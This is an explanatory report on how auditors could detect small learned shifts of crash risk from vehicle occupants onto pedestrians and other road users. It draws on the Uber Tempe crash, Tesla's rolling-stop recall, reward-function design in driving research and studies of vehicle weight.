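# Detecting Small Learned Shifts of Risk from Users onto Bystanders in Deployed Control Policies

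## What a risk shift is and what it is measured against

A control policy is the software that turns what a machine senses into actions. In a self-driving car, it sets the car's speed, its position in the lane, how much room it leaves a cyclist and when it brakes. Each of these affects the risk to both users and bystanders. Users are the people the machine carries or serves, which for a car mostly means its occupants. Bystanders are the people outside the machine whom it can harm: pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in other vehicles.

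A risk shift is a change of policy that lowers users' risk and raises bystanders' risk. For example, a new version of a car's software might keep further from oncoming lorries and so pass closer to the cyclists on its other side, making its occupants a little safer and the cyclists a little less safe. Developers now produce much of a control policy by machine learning, in which a program adjusts its own settings until it scores well on recorded or simulated driving, so a risk shift can arise without any engineer writing it down. A large shift would soon show up in crash records, but a shift of a few per cent, spread over millions of ordinary manoeuvres, is much harder for an auditor to find, whether the auditor is a regulator, an insurer, an academic or the company's own safety staff.

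### Counting harm to two groups

Injury counts mean little without the exposure, which is the amount of driving in which the injuries could have happened. Exposure for road vehicles is usually measured in miles, so the injury rate is the number of injuries per mile. The rate under one policy divided by the rate under a second policy, the baseline, is the rate ratio. A rate ratio of 1 means the rates are the same, 0.8 means the first policy's rate is 20% lower than the baseline's, and 1.1 means it is 10% higher.

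In an invented example, policy A injures 10 users and 10 bystanders over 10 million miles. Its replacement, policy B, injures 8 users and 11 bystanders over the same distance. The user rate ratio is 0.8 and the bystander rate ratio is 1.1, so bystanders' risk rises by 10%. The change from A to B is a risk shift even though total injuries fall by 5%, from 20 to 19.

That reading assumes the counts reflect the true rates, but counts this small could be well off. Luck alone can easily turn 10 injuries into 11. Statisticians therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole exercise. For two counts *a* and *b* over equal mileage, a common approximation is to take the natural logarithm of the ratio *b*/*a*, add and subtract 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*), and convert both results back to ratios.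 For the bystanders in the example, the interval runs from 0.47 to 2.59, so Policy B might have halved their injuries or more than doubled them. With a billion miles under each policy and the same proportions, the counts would be 1,000 and 1,100 and the interval would be 1.01 to 1.20, which only just excludes 1, the ratio for no difference.

It also matters which injuries are counted. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine a fleet of robotaxis that has twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers, with the trailing driver blamed every time. A count of the robotaxis' at-fault crashes would leave all of these out. But the people in the trailing cars are bystanders, and the robotaxis' unexpected braking has made them less safe. Koopman and Widen want companies to beat human drivers on both at-fault crashes and total crashes.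 The total is the count that matters for a risk shift, because a policy can shift risk onto bystanders while staying within the law.

### The measure S

A single number can express how differently a change has treated the two groups:

S = ln(bystander rate ratio) − ln(user rate ratio)

ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero for a ratio of 1, negative below 1 and positive above, and a halving and a doubling are equally far from zero. For policy B, S = 0.095 − (−0.223) = 0.318. Undoing the logarithm gives 1.375, so the number of bystanders injured per user injured has risen by 37.5%.

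An auditor can calculate S from four injury counts alone, because both rate ratios contain the same miles and the miles cancel. Police records are therefore enough, even if the auditor distrusts the company's mileage or has no mileage at all. However, the cancelling assumes that a mile exposes users and bystanders alike under both policies. If a fleet moves from city streets to motorways, it will meet far fewer pedestrians, and its S will fall even if the software hasn't changed.

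A larger problem is that the cancelling also removes the level of risk. If both of policy B's figures are halved, to 4 users and 5.5 bystanders, the rate ratios become 0.40 and 0.55. This is an unequal benefit, a change that lowers risk for both groups but less for bystanders. If the figures are doubled instead, to 16 and 22, both groups are much worse off. S is 0.318 for the original, halved and doubled figures. A finding of risk shift therefore needs two separate results, a user rate ratio below 1 and a bystander rate ratio above 1. A positive S follows from those two results but does not establish them.

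The two kinds of result also require different amounts of driving. If the counts kept to the proportions of the example, the confidence interval for S would exclude zero after about 160 million miles under each policy, but the interval for the bystander rate ratio would not exclude 1 until a little over 800 million. An auditor may therefore know that users have done better than bystanders long before knowing whether bystanders are worse off.

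### The choice of baseline

Human driving is the most familiar baseline. In 2017 an ethics commission of the German transport ministry set out what the industry now calls a positive risk balance, meaning that an automated vehicle should do no more harm than a human driver, and preferably less. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) quotes the commission's code, which gives the primary purpose of automated driving as improving safety "for all road users" and makes a licence depend on "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". A policy that cuts total harm but raises harm to bystanders meets the licensing condition but, on a strict reading, fails to improve safety for all road users. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that engineers usually state the balance as a fatality rate, and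 argues that a credible target should also account for how risk is distributed, including whether vulnerable road users bear more of it.

The baseline can instead be the previous system. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes both positive risk balance and GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), a rule that requires a new system to improve on existing or earlier ones. For software that companies update often, the previous version is the natural baseline.

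A third baseline is a feasible alternative, meaning another policy that the developer could have put in the same vehicle. Koopman and Widen show why this baseline matters with a hypothetical case they call a risk subsidy. Automated cars in this case have 10% fewer deaths than the human-driven fleet, but all of the gain comes from automatic emergency braking, which every automated car has and many older cars lack. Switching on the automated driver makes the car less safe than it would be with a person driving. Koopman and Widen also point to a 2023 analysis by Goodall, in which early adopters of one automation feature had an adjusted crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than with it off, though still much lower than that of the average American car.

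The result for Policy B differs under each baseline. All the figures below are invented, except for the 28% removed from the human record in the second row. That is the share of road deaths that involve alcohol or other impairment, according to *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, 2024). Applying it equally to injuries in both groups is an assumption.

| Baseline | Users and bystanders injured per 10 million miles | User rate ratio of B | Bystander rate ratio of B | Verdict on B |
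|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | 14 and 14 | 0.57 | 0.79 | Unequal benefit |
| Unimpaired human drivers | 10.1 and 10.1 | 0.79 | 1.09 | Risk shift |
| Policy A, the previous version | 10 and 10 | 0.80 | 1.10 | Risk shift |
| A feasible alternative | 9 and 9 | 0.89 | 1.22 | Risk shift, and more total harm |

S is 0.318 in every row, but whether policy B has harmed bystanders depends on which drivers we assume it replaced. Leaving drunk drivers out of the record alone reverses the answer.

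Which baseline is right depends on the question. A comparison with human driving helps show whether the cars should be on the road at all. A comparison with the previous version helps show whether an update made bystanders worse off, and a comparison with the feasible alternative helps show whether anyone could have avoided that. Auditors can also measure some baselines better than others, and human records are the messiest. Koopman and Widen report that deaths per mile in Pennsylvania differ by a factor of about five between the safest and the most dangerous type of road, and Koopman finds a factor of 3.4 between American states and about 3.5 between drivers aged 16 and 60. The average car on the road is also some 12 years old, while an automated one is usually new.

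Comparing a version with its predecessor on the same cars and streets avoids most of that. But every update restarts the count of miles, and the comparison lets small shifts accumulate. Ten updates that each raise bystanders' risk by 2% would probably all pass, though together they raise it by 22%. The feasible alternative may never have driven a mile, so an auditor has to estimate its record by simulation or by a trial.

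### Small choices over a large fleet

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it so that it kills one person instead. Many writers have applied this thought experiment to self-driving cars, and many engineers have replied that such situations almost never occur. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who study the psychology of machine ethics, agree that the scenario is unrealistic but argue that the trade-off it involves is an everyday one.

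*The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, a chapter by the same three, argues that every complex manoeuvre alters the relative probabilities of harm to passengers, other drivers and pedestrians. A car that favours certain manoeuvres may therefore be a little more likely to harm pedestrians and a little less likely to harm its passengers. The difference is minute for any one person on any one trip, but over thousands of cars and millions of miles it changes how many people die in each group, which raises the same question as the trolley problem. Rahwan's examples in Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* are where a car sits in its lane and how aggressively it overtakes. Krügel and Uhl (2022) make the broader claim in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that any manoeuvre in regular traffic redistributes risk.

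The chapter compares two hypothetical cars, one whose accidents kill two pedestrians for every passenger and another whose accidents kill seven. It asks whether society would accept the difference and whether buyers would flock to the second car. In the terms used above, S between the two cars is ln(3.5), or 1.25, a very large value. But the ratios alone don't show whether the second car is safer for pedestrians. If the first car kills 10 passengers and 20 pedestrians over some distance, and the second kills 4 and 28 over the same distance, the second has shifted risk from passengers onto pedestrians. If the second instead kills 2 and 14, pedestrians are safer than with the first car, even though the ratio is still 1 to 7. The example shows that software can embody a trade-off, but a regulator would need the death rates for both groups before acting on it.

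Bonnefon and his co-authors ask whether regulators should treat trade-offs in driving software the way many of them treated bull bars, which are metal frames on the front of a vehicle. Many regulators banned such bars because they did disproportionate harm to pedestrians and to people in other vehicles. Transport Victoria, an Australian state authority, explains that in a crash, a vehicle with a bull bar strikes the other vehicle higher up, closer to the chests and heads of the people inside, and that pointed corners and sharp edges add to the danger for other road users.

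The comparison with bull bars is good in principle but weaker in practice. An inspector can see a bull bar, remove it and crash the same vehicle with and without it. A learned preference for one lane position over another exists only as a tendency across many situations, so the inspector has to establish that it is there before anyone can argue about banning it.

### Statistical and intentional transfer

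Koopman and Widen divide what they call risk transfer into two kinds. Statistical risk transfer occurs when net harm falls but harm to a distinguishable group of road users rises against a relevant baseline. This can happen without anyone choosing who is harmed, since the pattern appears in aggregate harm. Their example is a series of crashes at emergency scenes, where public pressure forces a software update before anyone knows whether human drivers do worse there. The groups they worry about include road workers, children, cyclists and people with impaired mobility. Their definition is slightly broader than that of a risk shift because the people who benefit need not be the vehicle's users.

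Intentional risk transfer comes from a design decision about whom to endanger when a crash is unavoidable. Such events are expected to be a small fraction of mishaps. Under one simple proposed rule, once the software predicts that the car is likely to hurt someone, the car may steer or brake to reduce the harm, but it may not endanger anyone who was not already in its path. It could not swerve away from a tree into a pedestrian, even to save several occupants.

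The small learned shifts at issue here are statistical transfers, and the constraint would not apply to them because it takes effect only when harm is already likely. A car that habitually passes cyclists 10 centimetres closer than it needs to almost never comes close to a crash. A transfer can also change category. If an audit finds a statistical transfer that the company could remove at reasonable cost, and the company ships the policy unchanged, it is hard to still call the transfer unintended.

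They give three arguments against judging by net risk alone. First, deaths are so rare that a fleet must drive hundreds of millions of miles before its fatality rate means much. Second, it matters who is hurt. They imagine deaths falling by half while every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus, and they cite Goodall's remark that a vehicle which spares 1,000 occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable despite the 900 lives saved. Third, courts judge the particular act, so saving 1,000 lives does not excuse one homicide. They therefore consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient, and add a separate requirement to minimise or eliminate risk transfer. This is close to the recommendation of Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, that automated vehicles leave no category of road user at greater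 risk.

### Whether lower total harm is enough

One objection to blocking Policy B is that it injures one person fewer in every 10 million miles, so a regulator who blocks it accepts an extra injury because of how the injuries are divided. Supporters of early deployment say that the perfect should not be the enemy of the good. Koopman and Widen trace this slogan to a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, which popularised the idea that being 10% better than human drivers is reason enough to deploy.

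The reply is stronger if most people are users on some days and bystanders on others. Someone who divides their miles evenly between the two roles is safer over a year under policy B. This argument fails for people who are nearly always bystanders. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, expects them to be poorer, at least at first, because automated cars will start as a luxury. A policy that favours occupants would then make the wealthy safer and leave the risks of the road to everyone else. Berkey accepts the aim of reducing total harm and adds that the remaining risk should be distributed fairly.

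One of Berkey's cases also shows that favouring occupants does not always reduce total harm. A bus swerves into an automated car's path on a cliff road. If the car stays in its lane, there is about a 90% chance that the bus goes over the edge with 31 people aboard. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its single occupant faces a 10% risk of death and a considerable risk of serious injury. Staying in the lane protects the occupant but leads to about 28 expected deaths, compared with fewer than one if the car hits the wall. The argument from total harm supports a shift only if users gain more than bystanders lose, and this has to be shown for each shift.

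Koopman and Widen concede that a ban on risk transfer may reduce overall safety somewhat. Much of their argument is a prediction about what the public will tolerate, and there is little evidence for it. Krügel and Uhl found in a German survey that people who imagined themselves as passengers would accept a higher chance of an accident to spare others a worse one, but these were hypothetical choices made on a screen.

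How to judge B depends largely on whether a better policy is available. If the developer could deploy a policy that harms 8 users and 10 bystanders, that policy would be better than B on both total harm and fairness. If B is the best available policy, the disagreement is about values, and an audit cannot resolve it. In either case, the regulator needs the two rate ratios separately, because they cannot be recovered from total harm.

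### Learned, unintended and small

If an engineer had written the trade-off into the code as a rule, an auditor could read it. Berkey points out that such choices will almost certainly not take that form, because machine learning will determine how the vehicles behave in new types of conflict. Berkey thinks this doesn't change the ethics, since the values that should guide direct programming should also guide training. But it makes a great difference to detection, because the preference lies in a very large set of numerical settings, may appear in only some traffic situations, and can change with the next round of training.

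A control policy can shift risk onto bystanders without anyone intending it. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) explains that recent planning methods minimise risk as the vehicle estimates it from its own position, which can leave other people's risk unchanged or even raise it. Developers may have asked only for safety and be sincere when they deny any bias, and no document will record an intention to shift risk. An auditor therefore learns little from stated aims and has to look at how the vehicle behaves and who gets hurt.

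The small size of the shift is the worst of the three difficulties, and driving more miles only partly solves it. Suppose that half of a fleet's miles are on the safest roads and half are on roads five times as dangerous, roughly the spread that Koopman and Widen report for deaths in Pennsylvania. Moving 7.5% of the fleet's miles from the safe roads to the dangerous ones raises its overall rate by 10%, as much as the entire effect on bystanders in the example of policies A and B. More mileage narrows the confidence interval but does not remove this error. To find a small shift, auditors must know where and when the miles were driven about as precisely as they know the number of injuries.

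Delivery robots, drones and ships could all shift risk in the same way, but nearly all the evidence comes from road vehicles, because only they both expose a very large number of bystanders and have long-standing crash records. Even with road vehicles, deaths are rare. Koopman and Widen give about one per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million miles in the United Kingdom.

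## How a shift gets into driving software: reward functions, riders' preferences and Uber's delayed braking

In March 2018, Uber's self-driving test cars had a written rule that delayed braking for one second in an emergency, which could endanger bystanders. On the evening of 18 March, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

### Uber's one-second delay

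The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what the software did in the last seconds before the crash.

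Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then kept switching between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each switch discarded the record of her earlier positions, so the software predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane, when she was walking across the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside marked crossings. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to steer round her.

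At that point the braking rule applied. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by decelerating at more than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration of gravity, or by increasing its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car gave no warning that the delay had begun.

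If the danger remained after the second was up, the car braked as hard as the two limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

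The speeds in the NTSB's timeline allow a rough estimate of how the delay affected the impact speed. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. A constant deceleration of 7 m/s² over that distance would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left before impact. Removing the delay would therefore have helped much less with that limit still in place.

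Uber told investigators that it added the delay because of false alarms, in which the software detects a hazard that isn't there and makes an unnecessary extreme manoeuvre. The company had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

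Whether this was a risk shift depends on who gained from the delay. Needless hard braking can injure occupants and cause the car behind to run into them. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over the previous year and a half. In 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not say how many followed sudden braking. The delay may have protected occupants, but it may also have protected bystanders in the cars behind. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. It did not find that Uber had set out to favour occupants.

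The evidence is better on how the delay affected Herzberg. Volvo simulated 20 variations of how she might have walked, and its own emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the same situation with its September 2018 software, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash. Neither simulation isolates the effect of the delay, because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and Uber's new software also predicted pedestrians' paths differently.

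Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. An outsider could have watched nearly all of those trips without learning of the delay, because it mattered only when a hazard called for hard braking. The NTSB found it because Uber handed over the car's records, played back what the sensors had registered and explained how the software was meant to respond. Once Uber decided to remove the rule, it did so easily, shortening the delay in steps and then dropping it. It also let braking build up faster, at up to 20 m/s³, and let the car brake to soften an impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

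### Tesla's rolling stops

In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars over a function that it called "rolling stop". The cars had a test version of Full Self-Driving, software that steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision. According to Tesla's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, the function let the cars travel at up to 5.6 mph through junctions with stop signs on every approach, without stopping first.

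NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions. The driver had to have turned the function on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also had to have detected no relevant moving cars near the junction and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists, so these last two conditions protected only the people it detected.

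Tesla had introduced the function in October 2020 and knew of no related crashes or injuries. The company met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and, the day after the second meeting, decided to disable the function. NHTSA did not need crash statistics because the function was a named setting with a written list of conditions.

Rolling stops are close to a risk shift, because they save users time while people outside the car bear part of the added risk. They are not one in the strict sense, because they do not make users safer. An auditor who looked only for cases where users become safer and bystanders less safe would miss them.

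Incomplete stops came up again in February 2023, when Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the software. Fortune (2023) reported that NHTSA's examples of unsafe behaviour included not coming to a complete stop at stop signs. A car might roll through a stop sign because a rule allows it, because it detects the sign too late or because it has learned the habit from human drivers, and only the first of these causes would be visible in the settings.

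### Three ways to learn a shift

A policy could learn to favour its users because its training objective gives too little weight to harm outside the car, because it copies human drivers who favour themselves, or because the developer adjusts it using feedback from riders alone. No one has shown that any of these caused a risk shift in a deployed vehicle. The first has some support, because researchers have shown that published training objectives give far too little weight to collisions. The other two are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. The documented cases on public roads involve rules, settings and driving styles that companies chose.

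### Objectives that make crashes cheap

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to get the highest total score it can. The reward function is the formula that awards the points. Developers might give points for progress and deduct them for collisions, and the sizes of those numbers determine how much risk the program takes to arrive sooner.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten in detail and could calculate scores for nine of them. They first compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. The car that crashed scored higher under seven of the nine reward functions. In the reward function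 published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, a metre of progress added one point and the worst possible collision damage subtracted 0.00002 points.

For the two functions that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. Below that rate, driving scores better. One of the two functions came from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing road junctions. It deducts 0.01 points for every 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car waits out the 20-second time limit.

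| Outcome | Points for time | Other points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway across | 10 steps × −0.01 = −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Stay parked | 100 steps × −0.01 = −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cross successfully | 20 steps × −0.01 = −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |

Let *p* be the share of trips that succeed. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

−1 = 0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. That is 5.06 successful trips for every crash. Each successful trip covers about 20 metres and each crash happens halfway, so the car travels (5.06 + 0.5) × 20 metres between collisions, or about 110 metres. Under this reward function, a car that crashes once every 120 metres scores better than one that stays parked.

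The most cautious of the nine functions belonged to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and had an indifference point of 1.02 km per collision. (This result follows from a crash score of about −2,342, recalculated from the reward function, and not from the −515.71 printed in the paper.) Knox and colleagues compared the indifference points with rough estimates for American drivers. Even under LeTS-Drive's function, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, which implies that such drivers travel about 2,000 km per collision. Isele and colleagues' function would need a collision penalty of about 180,000, instead of 10, to set its indifference point at even that level.

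These were research projects, and one of the nine was a racing game. A reward function with a low crash penalty can also produce a policy that rarely crashes, since the program may learn to avoid collisions because they interrupt its progress. Low penalties have a practical purpose too, because a program that still drives badly may learn from a heavy penalty that it is best not to move. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a light penalty and raise it to its proper weight as the driving improves. Eight of the papers describe how the reward function was designed, and in all eight the researchers adjusted it by trial and error until the driving looked satisfactory. That method would probably correct a car that kept hitting things, but it is unlikely to correct one that passes pedestrians slightly too close.

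The results show that the functions undervalued collisions in general, but not that they undervalued harm to bystanders in particular, because most of them made no distinction between people inside and outside the car. A shift requires a further imbalance, and there is a possible one in the details Knox and colleagues collected on CIRL, a 2018 system by Liang and colleagues. CIRL deducted 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, and 100 points for every tenth of a second that the car overlapped the oncoming lane. Moving over the centre line for one second to give a pedestrian more room would therefore lose 1,000 points, ten times the penalty for hitting the pedestrian. The real difference was smaller, because a crash also ended the drive and forfeited any points still to come. Still, the function favoured keeping away from oncoming traffic, which endangers the car's occupants, even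 at greater risk to people at the roadside.

Knox and colleagues describe another imbalance. If a developer penalises both collisions and the cost of repairing the car, damage to the car counts twice. Hitting a lorry damages a car far more than hitting a cyclist does, so a program trained this way could learn to leave more room for lorries than for cyclists. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into separate penalties for harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs to the car. An auditor looking for a shift would also need to separate harm to occupants from harm to everyone else.

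Later work has turned from how heavily to penalise a collision to whose risk the software counts. The 2026 paper *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* found that planners minimising risk from the car's own position can raise it for others, and other researchers have deliberately built selfish planners. This work makes the mechanism more credible, but establishing it in a commercial car would require the company's actual training objective and a comparison of policies trained with and without the suspected imbalance.

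### Copying human drivers

A program can also learn to drive from recordings of human drivers. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, it learns to steer and brake as the driver did in the same situation. Its score depends only on how closely it matches the driver, so if the recorded drivers roll through stop signs or squeeze past cyclists, the program scores well by doing the same, regardless of who bears the risk.

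The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, estimated how many crashes self-driving cars would prevent if they made the same decisions as people. Its researchers categorised the driver errors behind more than 5,000 police-reported crashes, then assumed that every vehicle was self-driving, with perfect sensors and no drunk or sleeping drivers, but with human attitudes to risk. According to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), only about a third of the crashes would disappear: the 23% that resulted purely from perception errors and the 10% that involved an incapacitated driver. Decisions such as speeding or illegal manoeuvres had contributed to about 40% of the crashes.

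This is a projection, not a test of a trained system. The published figures don't separate the crashes by who was hurt, so we can't tell whether the remaining two-thirds would disproportionately hurt bystanders. But the figures suggest that a car can perceive the road much better than a person and still drive according to the same priorities.

Imitation also raises the problem of which baseline to use. A perfect copy of human driving would have a rate ratio of 1 for both groups when compared with human drivers, so that comparison would show no shift. If the copy replaced an earlier, more cautious version of the software, a comparison with that version could show a large increase in bystanders' risk.

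### Feedback from inside the car

A company that runs robotaxis can ask riders to rate each trip and can see whether they book again, but it gets no rating from a pedestrian who has to jump out of the way. Suppose a developer adjusts the software so that the car sets off a second sooner after someone crosses in front of it. Every rider on such a trip saves a second and may rate it a little higher. If the change injures one more pedestrian in every ten million trips, almost no riders will be in the car when someone is injured, so the average rating will hardly change.

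Knox and colleagues consider using ratings and repeat bookings to measure passengers' experience in a reward function, and they also list nearby pedestrians and cyclists among the people whose interests should count. In *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety*, Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020) explain that a manufacturer might neglect people outside the vehicle because passengers are its likely customers and the vehicle can collect data about them more easily. They quote Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes-Benz manager, who said in 2016 that if a car could be sure of saving only one person, it should "save the one in the car". Borenstein, Herkert and Miller worry that a company could keep improving passengers' safety while ignoring or playing down everyone else's.

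Riders' feedback could also protect bystanders, because many riders dislike close calls, but how much it would help is uncertain. One regular Waymo passenger in San Francisco told the Wall Street Journal that the cars sometimes went closer to other cars than a human driver would, and that she had thought "that was really close". She also said she was now happy to take them downtown, which she had avoided when they were less agile.

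*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes a change in how Waymo's driverless taxis behave. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco because the city's traffic is so busy, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane, which a Waymo will now pass by crossing a double yellow line, as a human driver would.

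Other people described less welcome changes. One man said a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of the car on a crosswalk. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn. Ludwick would not comment on individual incidents but said the cars are designed to respect the rules of the road.

None of this shows that riders' feedback caused the change. Ludwick's explanation was about traffic. A radio presenter, not Ludwick, suggested that the cars were doing it for their passengers, mentioning "risky maneuvers to get passengers where they're going" when introducing an interview with Bindley in WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). Ludwick also did not say whether engineers had written the new behaviour as rules or obtained it through training.

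The effect on bystanders is also unknown. A car that hesitates less may have fewer rear-end crashes because it confuses other drivers less, but setting off sooner leaves pedestrians less room for error. Waymo told Bindley that over 100 million driverless miles, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. That figure combines the cautious years with the assertive months, so it cannot show the effect of the change.

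Tesla lets drivers choose a driving style, and in October 2025 it added a profile called "Mad Max" to Full Self-Driving. According to the release note, reproduced in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, the profile has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing "Hurry" profile. Insurance Business' *Tesla under scrutiny as it slips out 'Mad Max' driving mode* reports that a slow profile called "Sloth" appeared at about the same time. Tesla also reposted a message recommending Mad Max to people who are running late, according to a Reuters report cited in Stocktwits' *NHTSA Reportedly Probing Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assist Mode For Safety Details*. Tesla thus offered its users speed through a setting that anyone can see. Faster driving probably increases the risk to the people inside the car as well, so Mad Max, like the rolling stop, trades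 safety for time.

NHTSA said it was asking Tesla for more information about the profile and that the person behind the wheel remained fully responsible for the driving (Carrier Management, 2025). Earlier that month the regulator had opened a wider investigation of 2.9 million Teslas after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes. On 3 December it sent Tesla detailed questions in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), with answers due by 19 January 2026. The request covers running red lights, entering oncoming lanes, misusing lanes at junctions and breaking the rules at railway crossings, but not speeding.

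NHTSA asked Tesla for the software version, place and time of each incident, and the numbers of people injured and killed. It also asked for the miles driven each month with the system on and off. That is most of the data needed to calculate a crash rate, but Tesla's tables have no column for the driving profile or for whether the injured people were inside or outside the car. An analyst might be able to recover both facts from the vehicle logs and police reports that NHTSA also requested. The miles would still not be divided by profile, so nobody could calculate whether Mad Max injures more bystanders per mile than Sloth. Even with mileage for each profile, the comparison would be difficult, because drivers choose the profile themselves and those in a hurry may take different roads at different times of day. Tesla could remove most of that difficulty by randomly assigning profiles to drivers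 who agreed to take part.

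## Heavier vehicles and automatic braking: looking for shifts in ordinary crash statistics

Long before software could drive, researchers used police crash reports to study whether some cars protect their occupants by putting other people at greater risk. The best-documented case is vehicle weight. Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something and the driver has not reacted, is a harder case because it helps most people on the road and may harm only those in the car behind. In both cases people drove the cars and no policy was learned, so the studies show what researchers can learn from ordinary crash statistics about a fixed feature of a vehicle.

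### Vehicle weight

When two cars collide, the lighter one changes speed more abruptly, which is worse for the people inside it. A heavier car therefore protects its owner and endangers whoever it hits. Anderson and Auffhammer (2011) measured both effects in *Pounds that Kill*, using police reports from eight American states, some going back to 1989. Many reports included the vehicle identification number, which they used to look up the car's weight. This gave them 4.8 million vehicles in two-vehicle collisions, 2.8 million of which had all the details needed for their main estimate.

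They entered each vehicle twice, once as the "striking" and once as the "struck" vehicle, regardless of who was at fault. Someone died in about 0.23% of the struck vehicles. An extra 1,000 pounds (454 kg) on the striking vehicle raised the probability of a death in the struck vehicle by 0.11 percentage points, or 47%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 52%. An extra 1,000 pounds on the struck vehicle itself lowered that probability by about 0.10 points. In a summary for Access Magazine, the two economists call adding weight a "zero sum game". The journal version, *Pounds That Kill* (2014), puts the increase in risk to the struck vehicle at 40–50%.

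In the first section's terms, the occupants of the heavier vehicle are the users and the people in the other car are the bystanders. Their death-risk ratios are about 0.57 and 1.47 respectively, so S is about 0.95, three times its value for the invented policy B. This is a clear risk shift, at least once a collision has happened.

Anderson and Auffhammer found little evidence that the 47% increase comes from heavy vehicles attracting aggressive drivers, who would have deadlier crashes in any car. They first looked at collisions between two vehicles of nearly equal weight. If aggression explained the increase, a collision between two heavy vehicles would usually involve two aggressive drivers, and an extra 1,000 pounds on both should raise the probability of a death by about 94%. The probability fell by 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Better protection in heavy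 cars could have hidden the effect of aggression, but weight made little difference to the dummies' head injuries in government crash tests against concrete barriers. In single-vehicle crashes, where aggressive drivers should also do worse, an extra 1,000 pounds raised the probability of a death by only 3%.

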